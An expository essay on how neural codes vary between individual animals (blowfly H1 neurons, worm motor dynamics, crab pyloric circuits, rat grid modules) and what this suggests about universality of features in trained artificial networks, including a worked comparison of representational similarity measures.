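# Individual differences in neural coding across animals and what they suggest about universality in artificial networks

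## Neural codes, individual differences and the universality claim

A neural code is how the activity of neurons carries information about a stimulus, place, action or decision. Neuroscientists who compare animals of one species find that some codes recur in every individual, while others differ between individuals even when the animals behave alike. Similarly, two artificial neural networks that learned the same task separately may produce the same results through the same internal workings or through different ones. Universality is the claim that such networks arrive at the same internal workings, and brains offer a second body of evidence on how far to expect it to hold.

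### Tuning curves and population codes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and experimenters usually summarise a neuron's activity as a rate in spikes per second. A tuning curve shows how that rate changes as some property of the stimulus changes. In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats while recording from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of visual processing. Many cells responded most to an edge at one orientation, and less the further the edge turned away from it.

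The firing rate of one such cell is ambiguous. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, note that a cell may respond equally to two edges tilted by the same angle to either side of its preferred orientation. A second cell with a different preferred orientation resolves the ambiguity. A population code uses many cells with different tuning curves, whose joint activity specifies the stimulus. With n cells, the response to a stimulus is a list of n rates, or a point in n-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how distinct the two stimuli are in the code.

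Many sensory neurons respond to several unrelated things, which conflicts with an older view that each neuron stands for one meaningful thing, from an oriented line at the early stages of processing to a hand or a friend's face at the last. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In an image-recognition network, the images that most strongly activated a direction resembled each other more than those that most strongly activated a single unit. The finding largely carried over to three sets of recordings from visual systems in the brain. Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, usually as such a direction. Two brains could therefore share a feature even if no single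 cell that carries it in one has a counterpart in the other.

### Why animals of one species differ

Genes explain part of the difference between brains, but how much depends on the trait measured. Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024), in *What makes each of us unique?*, review twin studies that estimate heritability at 82% for total brain volume and 36% for the thickness of one frontal region. Despite their shared upbringing, adoptive siblings resemble each other no more than children from different households do. Klaus Gärtner split eight-cell embryos of laboratory animals in two and gave each half to a different surrogate mother. In his experiments, neither genes nor shared environment could explain 70 to 80% of the variance in body weight. Leao and colleagues attribute this unexplained variation to chance events during development.

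Cloned grasshoppers show how chance in development affects a nervous system. Some grasshoppers reproduce without mating, so a laboratory can keep lines of clones. Each animal has about 17 large neurons that serve its three small extra eyes and are easy to recognise under the microscope. The number of these neurons depended on the genetic line. The position of their cell bodies varied by several hundred micrometres between clones, while the routes of their long fibres varied by only about 20. Whether a neuron formed synapses (connections) with a given target also depended on the genetic line, but the number of synapses did not. Even in this small circuit, whether individuals are the same depends on which feature is compared.

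Chance differences in wiring can affect behaviour. Fruit flies have a cluster of 22 to 68 visual neurons, and each neuron grows into one of two target areas by what appears to be a random process. Left-right asymmetry in this wiring predicted how directly an individual fly walked towards an object. When the experimenters bred from flies at the extremes, the offspring showed the full range again, which rules out an inherited cause.

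Experience is harder to exclude. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* reports lasting differences between genetically identical fish in highly standardised tanks, but notes that slight differences in water temperature, smell or the distribution of prey may have caused initial differences that feedback then enlarged. "Chance" in animal studies therefore means whatever variation remains after experimenters have controlled the genes and as much of the environment as they can.

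In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) imaged neural responses to 12 odours in genetically identical fruit flies. The responses were roughly alike across flies, but individuals differed in ways that their species and rearing do not predict. Part of the variation in one class of neurons correlated with which of two unpleasant odours a fly preferred. To test whether recent experience had produced this pattern, the researchers gave other flies exactly the sequence of odours that earlier flies had met during the preference test. Their responses did not reflect that sequence.

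### Artificial networks, units and seeds

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of many simple elements, called units or, loosely, neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, corresponds to a neuron's firing rate, and a unit has a tuning curve in the same sense that a neuron does.

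Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a trained network: an architecture (the plan of layers and connections), a dataset, a task expressed as a number to minimise, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights step by step from random starting values. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed are the closest computing equivalent of cloned animals kept in identical tanks.

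Comparing two artificial networks isolates developmental chance more completely than the fish comparison or any other animal experiment can. A researcher can give both networks the same data in the same order, vary only the starting weights, and then read out every weight and activation. Any difference between the networks therefore comes from the starting weights.

### The claim of 2020 and its four senses

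The best-known statement of universality comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020). *Zoom In* proposed three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: that features are the basic units of a network, that features and the weights between them form circuits which a person can read as small algorithms, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

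Their evidence came from image-recognition networks. Every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully had units that respond to curves at a particular orientation. Each also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side of their field and smooth texture on the other. Nobody had expected these detectors, which seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The same low-level features formed in several architectures, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection of objects.

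Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They noted that two units can correlate strongly and still detect different features. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will respond to many of the same pictures. A proper demonstration, they wrote, would characterise several features, show that those features recur across many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

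Universality matters in practice because taking a network apart by hand is slow, and if universality holds, what researchers learn from one model carries over to the next. Olah and colleagues imagined that this could lead to a "periodic table of visual features". They compared the alternative to a world where every species had a completely unrelated body plan, so biologists would study humans and a few domestic animals and ignore the rest. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

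Simon and colleagues describe a trend towards similar representations in networks that differ in seed, size, architecture and even kind of training data. Some researchers have extended this into the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable networks converge on one shared representation of the world. Simon and colleagues add that nobody fully knows how widely the convergence holds, and that its apparent extent depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

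Part of the trouble is that "the same" has several meanings. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, separate four of them:

- Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of them, produce the same outputs from the same inputs, for example the same predictions of the next word.
- Algorithmic universality means that they reach those outputs by the same steps. Networks that learn to sort lists might all sort correctly and still use different sorting procedures.
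- Representational universality means that their internal activity contains similar information, for instance that every language model keeps track of how far into the text it is.
- Implementational universality means that individual components do the same specialised job in each network.

Gurnee and colleagues stress that each of these senses of universality is usually a matter of degree. In their study they changed only the random seed, reasoning that this is the smallest possible variation and so gives a rough bound on the similarity to expect under larger ones. Even so, only 1 to 5% of individual neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, had a close counterpart in every other copy. That result limits implementational universality but does not settle the other three senses.

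### Four animals, two cells and three stimuli

The level of correspondence is how loosely one must compare two codes before they match. An invented example shows how much the choice of level affects whether codes match. An experimenter records two cells in each of four animals while showing three stimuli, A, B and C. The table gives the cells' firing rates in spikes per second and the straight-line distances between the three responses, plotted with cell 1's rate on the horizontal axis and cell 2's on the vertical.

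| Animal | Cell 1 (A, B, C) | Cell 2 (A, B, C) | Distances (A–B, A–C, B–C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 15, 0 | 0, 0, 20 | 15, 20, 25 |
| Swapped | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 15, 0 | 15, 20, 25 |
| Rotated | 20, 29, 4 | 0, 12, 12 | 15, 20, 25 |
| Distorted | 0, 12, 12 | 0, 9, 5 | 15, 13, 4 |

In the reference animal, cell 1 responds only to B and cell 2 only to C. The swapped animal has the same two tuning curves in the opposite cells. The rotated animal's responses form the same triangle as the reference animal's, turned anticlockwise by about 53 degrees, with a baseline of 20 spikes per second added to cell 1 so that no rate is negative. Neither of its cells is selective for one stimulus, and cell 2 responds equally to B and C. In the distorted animal, the triangle has a different shape, with B and C close together.

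**One-to-one matching** pairs each cell of one individual with a single cell of the other and measures how well their tuning curves agree. Let X and Y be the two individuals' response tables, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each cell. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) defines the distance as min ‖X − YP‖, where P runs over all reorderings of the cells and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences. A related score is the average correlation between partners under the best pairing. When the two individuals have unequal numbers of cells, as they nearly always do in real recordings, Khosla and Williams's soft matching lets a cell divide its match among several partners.

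The reference and swapped animals match perfectly on this test, with a score of 1. The rotated animal scores 0.64 against the reference and the distorted animal scores 0.67, even though the rotated animal's distances are exactly right and the distorted animal's are wrong. A stricter and a looser comparison can therefore disagree about which of two individuals is the closer match, as well as about how similar two individuals must be to count as matching.

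**Linear mapping** predicts each cell of one individual from a weighted sum of the other's cells, plus a constant. The usual score is the share of variance that the best weights explain, R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², where B holds the weights and each column has its mean removed. Here every pair of animals matches perfectly. For example, cell 1 of the distorted animal equals 0.8 times cell 1 of the reference animal plus 0.6 times its cell 2. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that the score depends on which animal is used to predict the other. If a fifth animal had two cells that both copied cell 1 of the reference animal, the reference animal would predict it completely, but the fifth animal would explain only a quarter of the variance in the reference animal's cell 2.

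**Canonical correlation analysis** treats the two individuals equally. It finds a weighted sum of the cells in each individual such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the average of the correlations. For our four animals, all of these correlations are 1.

That unanimity is uninformative, for a reason that also applies to real data. A linear map with a constant can carry any three points that are not in a line onto any other three, so with two cells and three stimuli the fit always succeeds. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove more generally, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent dimensions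 as there are stimuli. A fourth stimulus would make it possible for the fit to fail. If that stimulus drove both cells of the reference animal at 10, the weights fitted to A, B and C would predict 14 and 8.5 in the distorted animal, and the experimenter could compare those predictions with the measured responses. Researchers therefore fit the weights on some stimuli and test them on others.

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) compares two codes without matching individual cells. For each code, it builds a table of how similar the responses to each pair of stimuli are, then compares the two tables, usually by rank correlation. In the example, the reference, swapped and rotated animals have a rank correlation of 1 with one another. The distorted animal's table has the reverse order, so its rank correlation with each of them is −1.

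RSA requires no fitting, which makes it convenient when the recorded units have no natural counterparts. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes its use to compare electrode recordings in monkeys with brain scans in humans. Researchers often measure dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two response patterns, as in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026). With only two cells, this correlation can only be 1 or −1, which is why the example above uses plain distances. The choice also matters in larger recordings, because rotations, reflections and constant shifts don't change plain distances, but adding a baseline to some cells does change the correlations between patterns. Using ranks also loses information, since an animal with distances of 10, 11 and 12 would match the reference perfectly.

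Of the six possible pairs of animals, one meets the one-to-one matching criterion, three have equal distances, and all six are related by a linear map. Equal distances guarantee that a linear map exists, but not the reverse. At the loosest level, all four codes distinguish A, B and C, so four animals that had learned a different action for each stimulus could behave identically. This loosest level corresponds to functional universality, while one-to-one matching tests implementational universality, and distances and linear maps concern representation. None of these comparisons settles whether universality holds in the algorithmic sense, since two networks can hold the same information in the same arrangement but use it differently.

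### Noise and repeat measurements

The table above leaves out noise. A real neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same stimulus appears, so recording the reference animal twice would produce two different tables. A difference between two animals is evidence of individuality only where it exceeds the difference between repeat measurements of one animal. Noise also affects how well an animal can tell stimuli apart. If firing rates fluctuate by four or five spikes per second, the distorted animal will often confuse B with C, but the other three animals will not.

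The standard remedy is to split the trials in half. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, set out the correction for a mapping from animal 1 to animal 2:

corrected match = r(prediction, response) / √(r(prediction, prediction) × r(response, response))

The corrected match is a ratio. Its numerator is the correlation between a prediction fitted on one half of the trials and the response in the other half. Its denominator combines two measures of repeatability across halves, one for the prediction and one for the response. If the numerator is 0.6 and both repeatabilities are 0.9, the corrected match is 0.67, and a real difference between the animals remains. If both repeatabilities are 0.6, the corrected match is 1, and there is no sign of individuality. The derivation assumes high correlations and well-behaved noise, and a repeatability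 of 0.6 already stretches these assumptions. The correction is therefore least reliable for noisy cells, which need it most.

Feather and colleagues report that similarity between two brains typically falls below the ceiling set by noise within one brain, as expected if individuals differ. They argue that comparisons of networks with brains should include both this ceiling and the similarity between brains, because a network need not resemble a brain more closely than another brain does. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, extend this idea by comparing models with brains only through the strictest kind of mapping that succeeds between real animals.

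Noise can also hide individuality. In the fly experiment, Churgin and colleagues found that neural responses explained about 20% of the variance in odour preference. Behaviour and imaging both drift and contain sampling error. Without these sources of noise, the researchers estimated that the figure would be 46%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 90%.

In a trained network, trial-to-trial noise hardly matters, because units give essentially the same activations each time the same input arrives. But a search through tens of thousands of units for the best match will turn up some high correlations by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared each unit's highest correlation with any unit in another network to its highest correlation with random mixtures of that network's units, and counted only the amount by which the first exceeded the second.

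## The same identified neuron in different animals

In most brains, a cell in one animal has no known counterpart in another, so experimenters must choose how to match them. But many invertebrate neurons are individually named, and experimenters can find the same neuron in every member of the species. This fixes the pairing in advance, so no choice of alignment can create or hide a difference between animals.

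### One motion-sensitive neuron in nine flies

A fly has one H1 neuron in each half of its brain. H1 fires rapidly when the scene in front of one eye moves from back to front, and falls almost silent when the scene moves the other way. In *Universality and Individuality in a Neural Code*, Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues (2000) recorded from H1 in nine wild-caught blowflies. Each fly watched about 30 light and dark vertical bars that moved in a random walk, jumping to a new position every 2 milliseconds. Every fly saw the same 40-second sequence 90 times, which let the researchers distinguish a fly's own trial-to-trial noise from differences between flies.

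They cut each recording into 2-millisecond bins and wrote 1 for a spike and 0 for none, so a run of bins forms a binary word such as 010001. Let Pᵢ(W) be the probability that fly i produces word W at any time during the film, and let P(W) be the average of these probabilities over all nine flies. The information that one word gives about which fly produced it is

I(word → identity) = average over flies of Σ Pᵢ(W) log₂ [Pᵢ(W) / P(W)],

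where the sum runs over all words. It is zero if all flies have the same vocabulary. A second version uses the probability of each word at one particular moment of the film, then averages over moments. It measures how well an observer who also knows the stimulus could identify the fly.

A hypothetical example shows why both identity measures are needed. Two flies each produce "spike" half the time and "silence" half the time, but one spikes when the bars move left and the other when they move right. An observer who sees only a word learns nothing about which fly produced it, but one who also knows the stimulus can identify the fly, which gives 1 bit of information. An observer who knows the fly can read the direction of motion from each word, while one who has only the average of the two codes learns nothing about direction. In general, the information about the stimulus that an observer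 loses by using an averaged code equals the second identity measure (word and stimulus) minus the first (word alone).

In the real flies, words alone gave about 5 bits per second about a fly's identity, while words together with the stimulus gave 32, so most of the individuality was in how flies paired words with stimuli. At the higher rate, an observer could tell a typical pair of flies apart in about 30 milliseconds, roughly the time in which a chasing fly uses visual motion to steer. An observer could extract 64 bits per second about the motion with an averaged codebook, and an average of 92.3 with each fly's own codebook.

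Much of the difference came from the timing of spikes. Schneidman and colleagues calculated that spikes taken one at a time would carry 1.64 bits each on average, but whole spike trains carried 2.39 bits per spike. The extra information came from patterns of spikes and gaps, and more than half of it disappeared with the averaged codebook. The words had similar general meanings in the two flies the researchers compared in detail. In both, spikes followed motion in one direction and long silences followed motion in the other. The flies differed mainly in the delay, width and size of the burst of motion that typically preceded a given word.

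The nine flies were much more alike in efficiency. Their firing rates ranged from 22 to 63 spikes per second, and their information rates from about 50 to 150 bits per second, but the information per spike varied by only about 10% between flies. Coding efficiency, the share of a spike train's total variability that carries information about the stimulus, was 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Efficiency describes the code as a whole, so two codes could be equally efficient without sharing a single word. The similar values are therefore good evidence that all nine neurons are about equally efficient, but weak evidence that they encode the stimulus in the same way.

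Wild flies differ in genes, age and experience, and any of these could explain their individual codes. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* (Kfir, Renan and colleagues, 2012) tested genes and experience in 24 flies. Six blowflies and six flesh flies, which belong to a different family, lived under the same laboratory conditions. Twelve more flesh flies lived outdoors after pupation, half in a clear cage among bushes and half behind a white curtain that let in light but hid the view.

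The code differed between the two families of fly, but the view had no significant effect on it. The average distance between two flies' responses to the same moments of film was 20.7 bits per second when the flies came from different families and 14.0 when they came from the two outdoor groups of flesh flies. Blowflies conveyed about 20% more information than flesh flies but used about 45% more spikes, so the information per spike, which was nearly constant among the nine blowflies in the earlier experiment, differs between families.

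Kfir and colleagues suggest that genes may regulate the individual differences too. Their experiment does not test this directly, because they did not compare relatives, and chance in development could also make flies of one family differ. With groups of six, they could also have missed a modest effect of rearing. The comparison between families is limited because they identified H1 in flesh flies only by its responses, and could not rule out having recorded another neuron with the same properties.

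### Individual neurons and shared dynamics in worms

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all their connections. Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, analysed existing recordings of about 100 neurons in each of five genetically identical worms. The worms could not move during the recordings, so "backing" and "turning" refer to motor commands, the patterns of activity that accompany those movements in freely crawling worms. Only 15 neurons could be identified with certainty in all five worms.

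RIML, one of the 15 neurons, activates a neuron that triggers backing. During backing commands, RIML's activity followed a consistent course within each worm but a different course in different worms (p < 0.001), and the average over worms resembled no individual worm's activity. Another neuron, ALA, was noisy during backing. Its activity varied greatly from one occasion to the next but did not differ significantly between worms. RIML's activity was fairly consistent across worms during one kind of turn, which makes it unlikely that the experimenters had mislabelled the neuron. Most of the 15 neurons differed between individuals during at least one type of command.

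Brennan and Proekt then tried to detect the start of backing from the activity of these neurons. Within one worm, this worked about as well with 15 neurons as with all 100. But when they averaged each neuron's activity over four worms and used the result to detect the start of backing in the fifth, they did no better than chance.

They succeeded by modelling the population's joint activity instead. They estimated how likely each pattern of activity was to lead to each other pattern about a third of a second later, then looked for routes that the activity followed repeatedly. These routes formed two loops. Two numbers, one for the loop and one for the position along it, were enough to describe what the worm's nervous system was doing. Neuroscientists use the term "latent dynamics" for such a summary of the main joint patterns and how they change over time. They also look for latent dynamics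 in the motor cortex of mammals, where individual cells can't be matched from one animal to another.

A model built from recordings of four worms identified the fifth worm's motor command 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a model built from all five. It also predicted, up to 30 seconds ahead, when 11 worms from a separate experiment would switch from backing up to moving forward. The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.74, even though the new recordings shared only 8 to 13 neurons with the old ones.

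The labels for the motor commands came from neural activity, especially that of a neuron called AVA, so the predictions could be partly circular. Brennan and Proekt therefore removed AVA from both datasets, and the predictions still held. The failure of the neuron-by-neuron approach is less conclusive, because it shows only that the average of four worms predicts a fifth poorly. A linear mapping from one worm's neurons to another's might have succeeded, but Brennan and Proekt did not fit one.

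### Degeneracy in the crab's stomach circuit

Degeneracy means that different mechanisms produce the same function. It could apply to rats that reach the same decisions by different internal routes, but the most thorough evidence comes from a much simpler circuit in crabs and lobsters. Their stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells, drives the muscles of the stomach. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order. The PD cells and a pacemaker cell called AB inhibit the other two types, which fire as they rebound from the inhibition.

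Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the combined AB and PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mixture of ion channels, the pores that let charge into and out of a cell. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from absent to very strong. Combining these in every possible way gave 20,250,000 circuits.

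About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test. They measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst, and kept the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included every combination of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered their full range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Even among groups of circuits whose features all matched to within 10%, most synapses varied over the whole range.

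A simulation shows which circuits could work, but animals might use only a narrow subset of them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases of models are enough to show how real circuits are built. Measurements in animals are more direct evidence. Goaillard and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, recorded the rhythm in 69 wild-caught crabs. Its period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds across crabs but hardly changed from cycle to cycle within a crab. Each cell type began and ended its burst at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every animal.

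The underlying components varied more. The standard deviation of synaptic strength onto LP was 32.5% of the mean for the AB synapse and 40.5% for the PD synapse. In crabs where one synapse was strong, the other tended to be weak, so the total inhibition varied by only 18.9%. If the two had varied independently, the figure would have been about 26%. Measurement error cannot explain most of the spread, because ion-channel gene activity was much more similar between the two PD cells of one crab than between PD cells from different crabs.

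Individual crabs share a neural code but differ in the mechanism behind it. Their named cells fire at the same points in the cycle, but the channels and synapses that produce this timing differ between animals. In the worm, the activity of the named cells itself differs, and individuals resemble each other only in the joint dynamics of the population.

Averages can also mislead because of degeneracy. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes 164 model neurons that each fired one spike per burst. A model neuron built from the averages of their ion-channel settings fired three spikes per burst.

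This freedom has limits. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022), the parameters that most affected the timing of bursts varied least between animals. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why some parameters should be tightly constrained and others loose. Near the best setting, moving the parameters a distance d in a given direction reduces performance by about ½λd², where λ is the stiffness of that direction. In a model of the crab circuit with 20 parameters, λ differed between directions by a factor of about 10¹⁰. The distance that causes a given loss is proportional to 1/√λ, so some combinations of parameters could move about 100,000 times as far as others for the same loss.

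Bauer and colleagues found a similar spread in an image-recognition network with about 270,000 parameters, trained until it classified every training image correctly. Only about ten directions were stiff, one for each category of image. Separately trained networks could therefore have very different weights and perform equally well. They might still have the same features, just as crabs with different channels and synapses have cells that fire in the same pattern.

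### What perturbations reveal

If two circuits produce the same rhythm by different means, a disturbance may affect them differently. Marder reviews experiments that tested this by changing the temperature, which alters every ion channel, some more than others. From 7°C to 23°C, the pyloric rhythm sped up but kept its pattern in nearly all crabs. At higher temperatures it broke down, in different ways in different animals. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the pacemaker cells and found similar differences. Above 23°C, the pacemaker sped up in some crabs, slowed in others and stopped in many.

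Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, collected recordings from 426 crabs, divided them into 20-second segments and sorted the segments by spike pattern. Extreme acidity, heat or potassium made the regular rhythm less common and produced various irregular ones. In 141 crabs, the experimenters also cut off the chemical signals that reach the circuit from other ganglia. About 30% of the resulting segments lost the normal pattern, and the responses varied strikingly between animals. But where the rhythm stayed regular, it typically slowed.

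Some of the differences come from what has happened to the animal rather than from how its circuit was built. Crabs that had spent weeks in warm water kept their rhythm at higher temperatures, and the temperature at which the rhythm broke down also differed between years with warmer and cooler seas. Marder notes that past treatment with high potassium can leave changes that last for hours and don't show until the next disturbance. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues found fewer regular rhythms when an electrode had pierced the cells, so damage during an experiment can matter too.

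Some disturbances reveal much less than others about how individual circuits differ. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023) reports that in two other crab species, cold disrupted the rhythm in a fairly consistent order. The rhythm slowed, one cell type (usually LP) dropped out, and then the PD cells failed. Heat produced no common sequence, although the variation in the underlying circuits was presumably the same. A test that uses only one kind of disturbance can therefore miss differences in mechanism, and the same caution applies to artificial networks that agree on ordinary inputs. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, applying several of the circuit's natural chemical signals together at intermediate concentrations also made crabs' rhythms more alike.

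## Grid cells in rats and in trained networks

A grid cell fires in such a regular pattern that three numbers describe most of it. Experimenters can compare those numbers between rats without pairing cells, which is useful because they cannot find the same grid cell in two rats the way they can find H1 in two flies. Some artificial networks trained to keep track of position develop units with the same kind of pattern, so researchers can also use grid cells to compare brains directly with networks.

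### Hexagons, modules and path integration

Grid cells are especially common in the medial entorhinal cortex, the main source of input to the hippocampus. As a rat explores an open box, each grid cell fires whenever the animal crosses one of many evenly spaced patches of floor, called firing fields. The fields form a lattice of equilateral triangles, so each field has six nearest neighbours arranged in a hexagon. Grid cells differ from one another in the spacing between neighbouring fields, the orientation of the lattice, and its phase, meaning how far it is shifted sideways (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014, *Network mechanisms of grid cells*). Place cells in the hippocampus also fire at particular locations, but their fields form no regular lattice.

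A grid module is a group of grid cells in one animal that share spacing and orientation. The cells differ in phase, and their fields together cover the whole floor.

Grid cells appear to support path integration, which is keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, a genetic change in mice disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

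Dorrell and Whittington also explain why a module suits this task. Suppose one cell is active and the animal steps 10 cm north. The next cell to fire should be the one whose lattice lies 10 cm further north, whichever of the first cell's fields the animal was in, so one rule works everywhere. If each cell had several irregularly scattered fields, the brain would need to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

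Each grid cell in a module fires the same way at positions one lattice spacing apart, so a single module cannot distinguish those positions. Combining several modules with different spacings resolves the ambiguity. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, give the example of an animal on an 8-metre track that needs to know its position to within a metre. Eight place cells could do this, one for each metre. Six grid cells could also do it, if they were split into three modules of two. The first pair would distinguish the two halves of the track, the second would distinguish the quarters within each half, and the third would distinguish the individual metres within each quarter.

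The hexagonal pattern probably arises from interactions between cells. In the model that Moser and colleagues favour, each cell on a sheet inhibits every other cell within a fixed distance. Activity settles into separate bumps, packed as closely as the inhibition allows, and the densest packing is hexagonal. Signals about the animal's speed and direction push the whole pattern across the sheet, so each cell fires at regular intervals as the animal moves. Pinwheels in the visual cortex may also self-organise.

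### Module spacings in fifteen rats

*The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (Stensola, Stensola and colleagues, 2012) reported recordings of 968 grid cells in 15 rats, with up to 186 cells in one animal. Earlier experiments had recorded about a dozen per animal. Within each of the 15 rats, grid spacing increased in steps from the top of the medial entorhinal cortex to the bottom, although it had seemed to increase smoothly in data pooled from many rats. In one rat, 62 cells fell into four modules with mean spacings of 39, 48, 65 and 97 cm. In every animal, cells with similar spacing also had more similar orientations than cells with different spacing. The researchers found at most four or five modules in any rat, although their electrodes never covered more than about half of the region's length.

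Each module also responds to the surroundings as a unit. When the experimenters shortened a familiar box from 150 to 100 cm by moving one wall, cells of the same module always responded together. The module with the smallest spacing hardly changed its pattern, while modules with larger spacings compressed theirs to fit the shorter side.

Every rat had modules, but the spacing of the modules differed widely between rats and did not cluster around common values. One rat had electrodes in both hemispheres, and its left and right modules differed by an average of only 1.4 cm in spacing and 0.6 degrees in orientation. If chance events within each patch of tissue set the spacing, the two hemispheres of one rat should differ about as much as two rats do. In fruit flies, wiring that arises by chance does differ between the two sides of the brain. The rat's result suggests a cause that acts on both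 hemispheres, such as genes, experience or connections between the two sides, but it comes from a single animal.

The average ratio between successive spacings varied less. It was 1.40 from the first module to the second and 1.43 for each of the next two steps, with an overall mean of 1.42. This is close to the square root of 2, the ratio at which the area of each hexagon would double from one module to the next. Stensola and colleagues argue that the constant average implies a genetic mechanism, and that experience may adjust the actual spacings.

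The reported standard deviation of 0.02 makes the ratio look more uniform than it is. It matches the spread of the three averages, but the ratios in individual rats vary much more. In the rat with four modules described above, they were about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. Across several datasets, Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, give a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for single pairs of modules and 1.4 to 1.7 for dataset averages. An undetected module could explain some of the highest ratios, because two successive ratios of 1.42 multiply to about 2.0, but it could not explain the lowest. Dorrell and Whittington say it is unclear whether a constant ratio describes the data well, partly because recording several modules at once is difficult.

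Wei and colleagues offer a reason to expect ratios in roughly this range. They assume that the brain uses as few grid cells as it can to represent position with a given precision. If each module's spacing is r times that of the next smaller one, then larger values of r require fewer modules. But each module then needs more cells, because its fields must be small relative to its spacing. In two dimensions, the number of cells per module is proportional to r² and the number of modules to 1/ln r, so the total is proportional to

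r² / ln r,

which is smallest when r is the square root of e, or about 1.65. With more realistic assumptions about how the brain reads the code, the best ratio lies between 1.4 and 1.7.

However, the number of cells required changes little near the best ratio. By the formula above, ratios of 1.42 and 2.0 each require only about 6% more cells than the best ratio, while a ratio of 1.2 requires about 45% more. Much of the variation between rats would therefore add few cells, just as the crab's stomach circuit tolerates large changes in some of its parameters. Wei and colleagues also predict modest variation in the ratio within and between animals.

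Kang and Balasubramanian show how a developing brain could form modules without a separate instruction for each. They simulated 12 sheets of cells in which the reach of inhibition increased gradually from one sheet to the next. When the sheets were unconnected, the grid spacing increased gradually too. When each sheet excited its neighbour, adjacent sheets tended to keep the same lattice. Once the difference in inhibition became too great, the spacing jumped to a value at which many peaks of the two lattices still coincided. In ten runs from different random starting states, the ratio of grid spacings between modules averaged 1.74, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Changing the balance of excitation and inhibition gave other ratios. In this model, individual differences in the ratio would come from differences in the strength or reach of connections, and hardly at all from the random starting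 state.

### Variation within modules and between cells

Even grid cells in the same module do not have exactly the same spacing. Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding*, analysed recordings of 420 grid cells in eight modules. To separate real variation from noise, they cut each recording into 30-second pieces, divided the pieces at random into two halves and measured every cell in each half. A cell's spacing differed by 1.7 cm on average between the two halves, and by 3.6 cm from that of other cells in its module. For orientation, the figures were 1.4 and 1.9 degrees. Spacing therefore varies well above the noise, but orientation only slightly above it.

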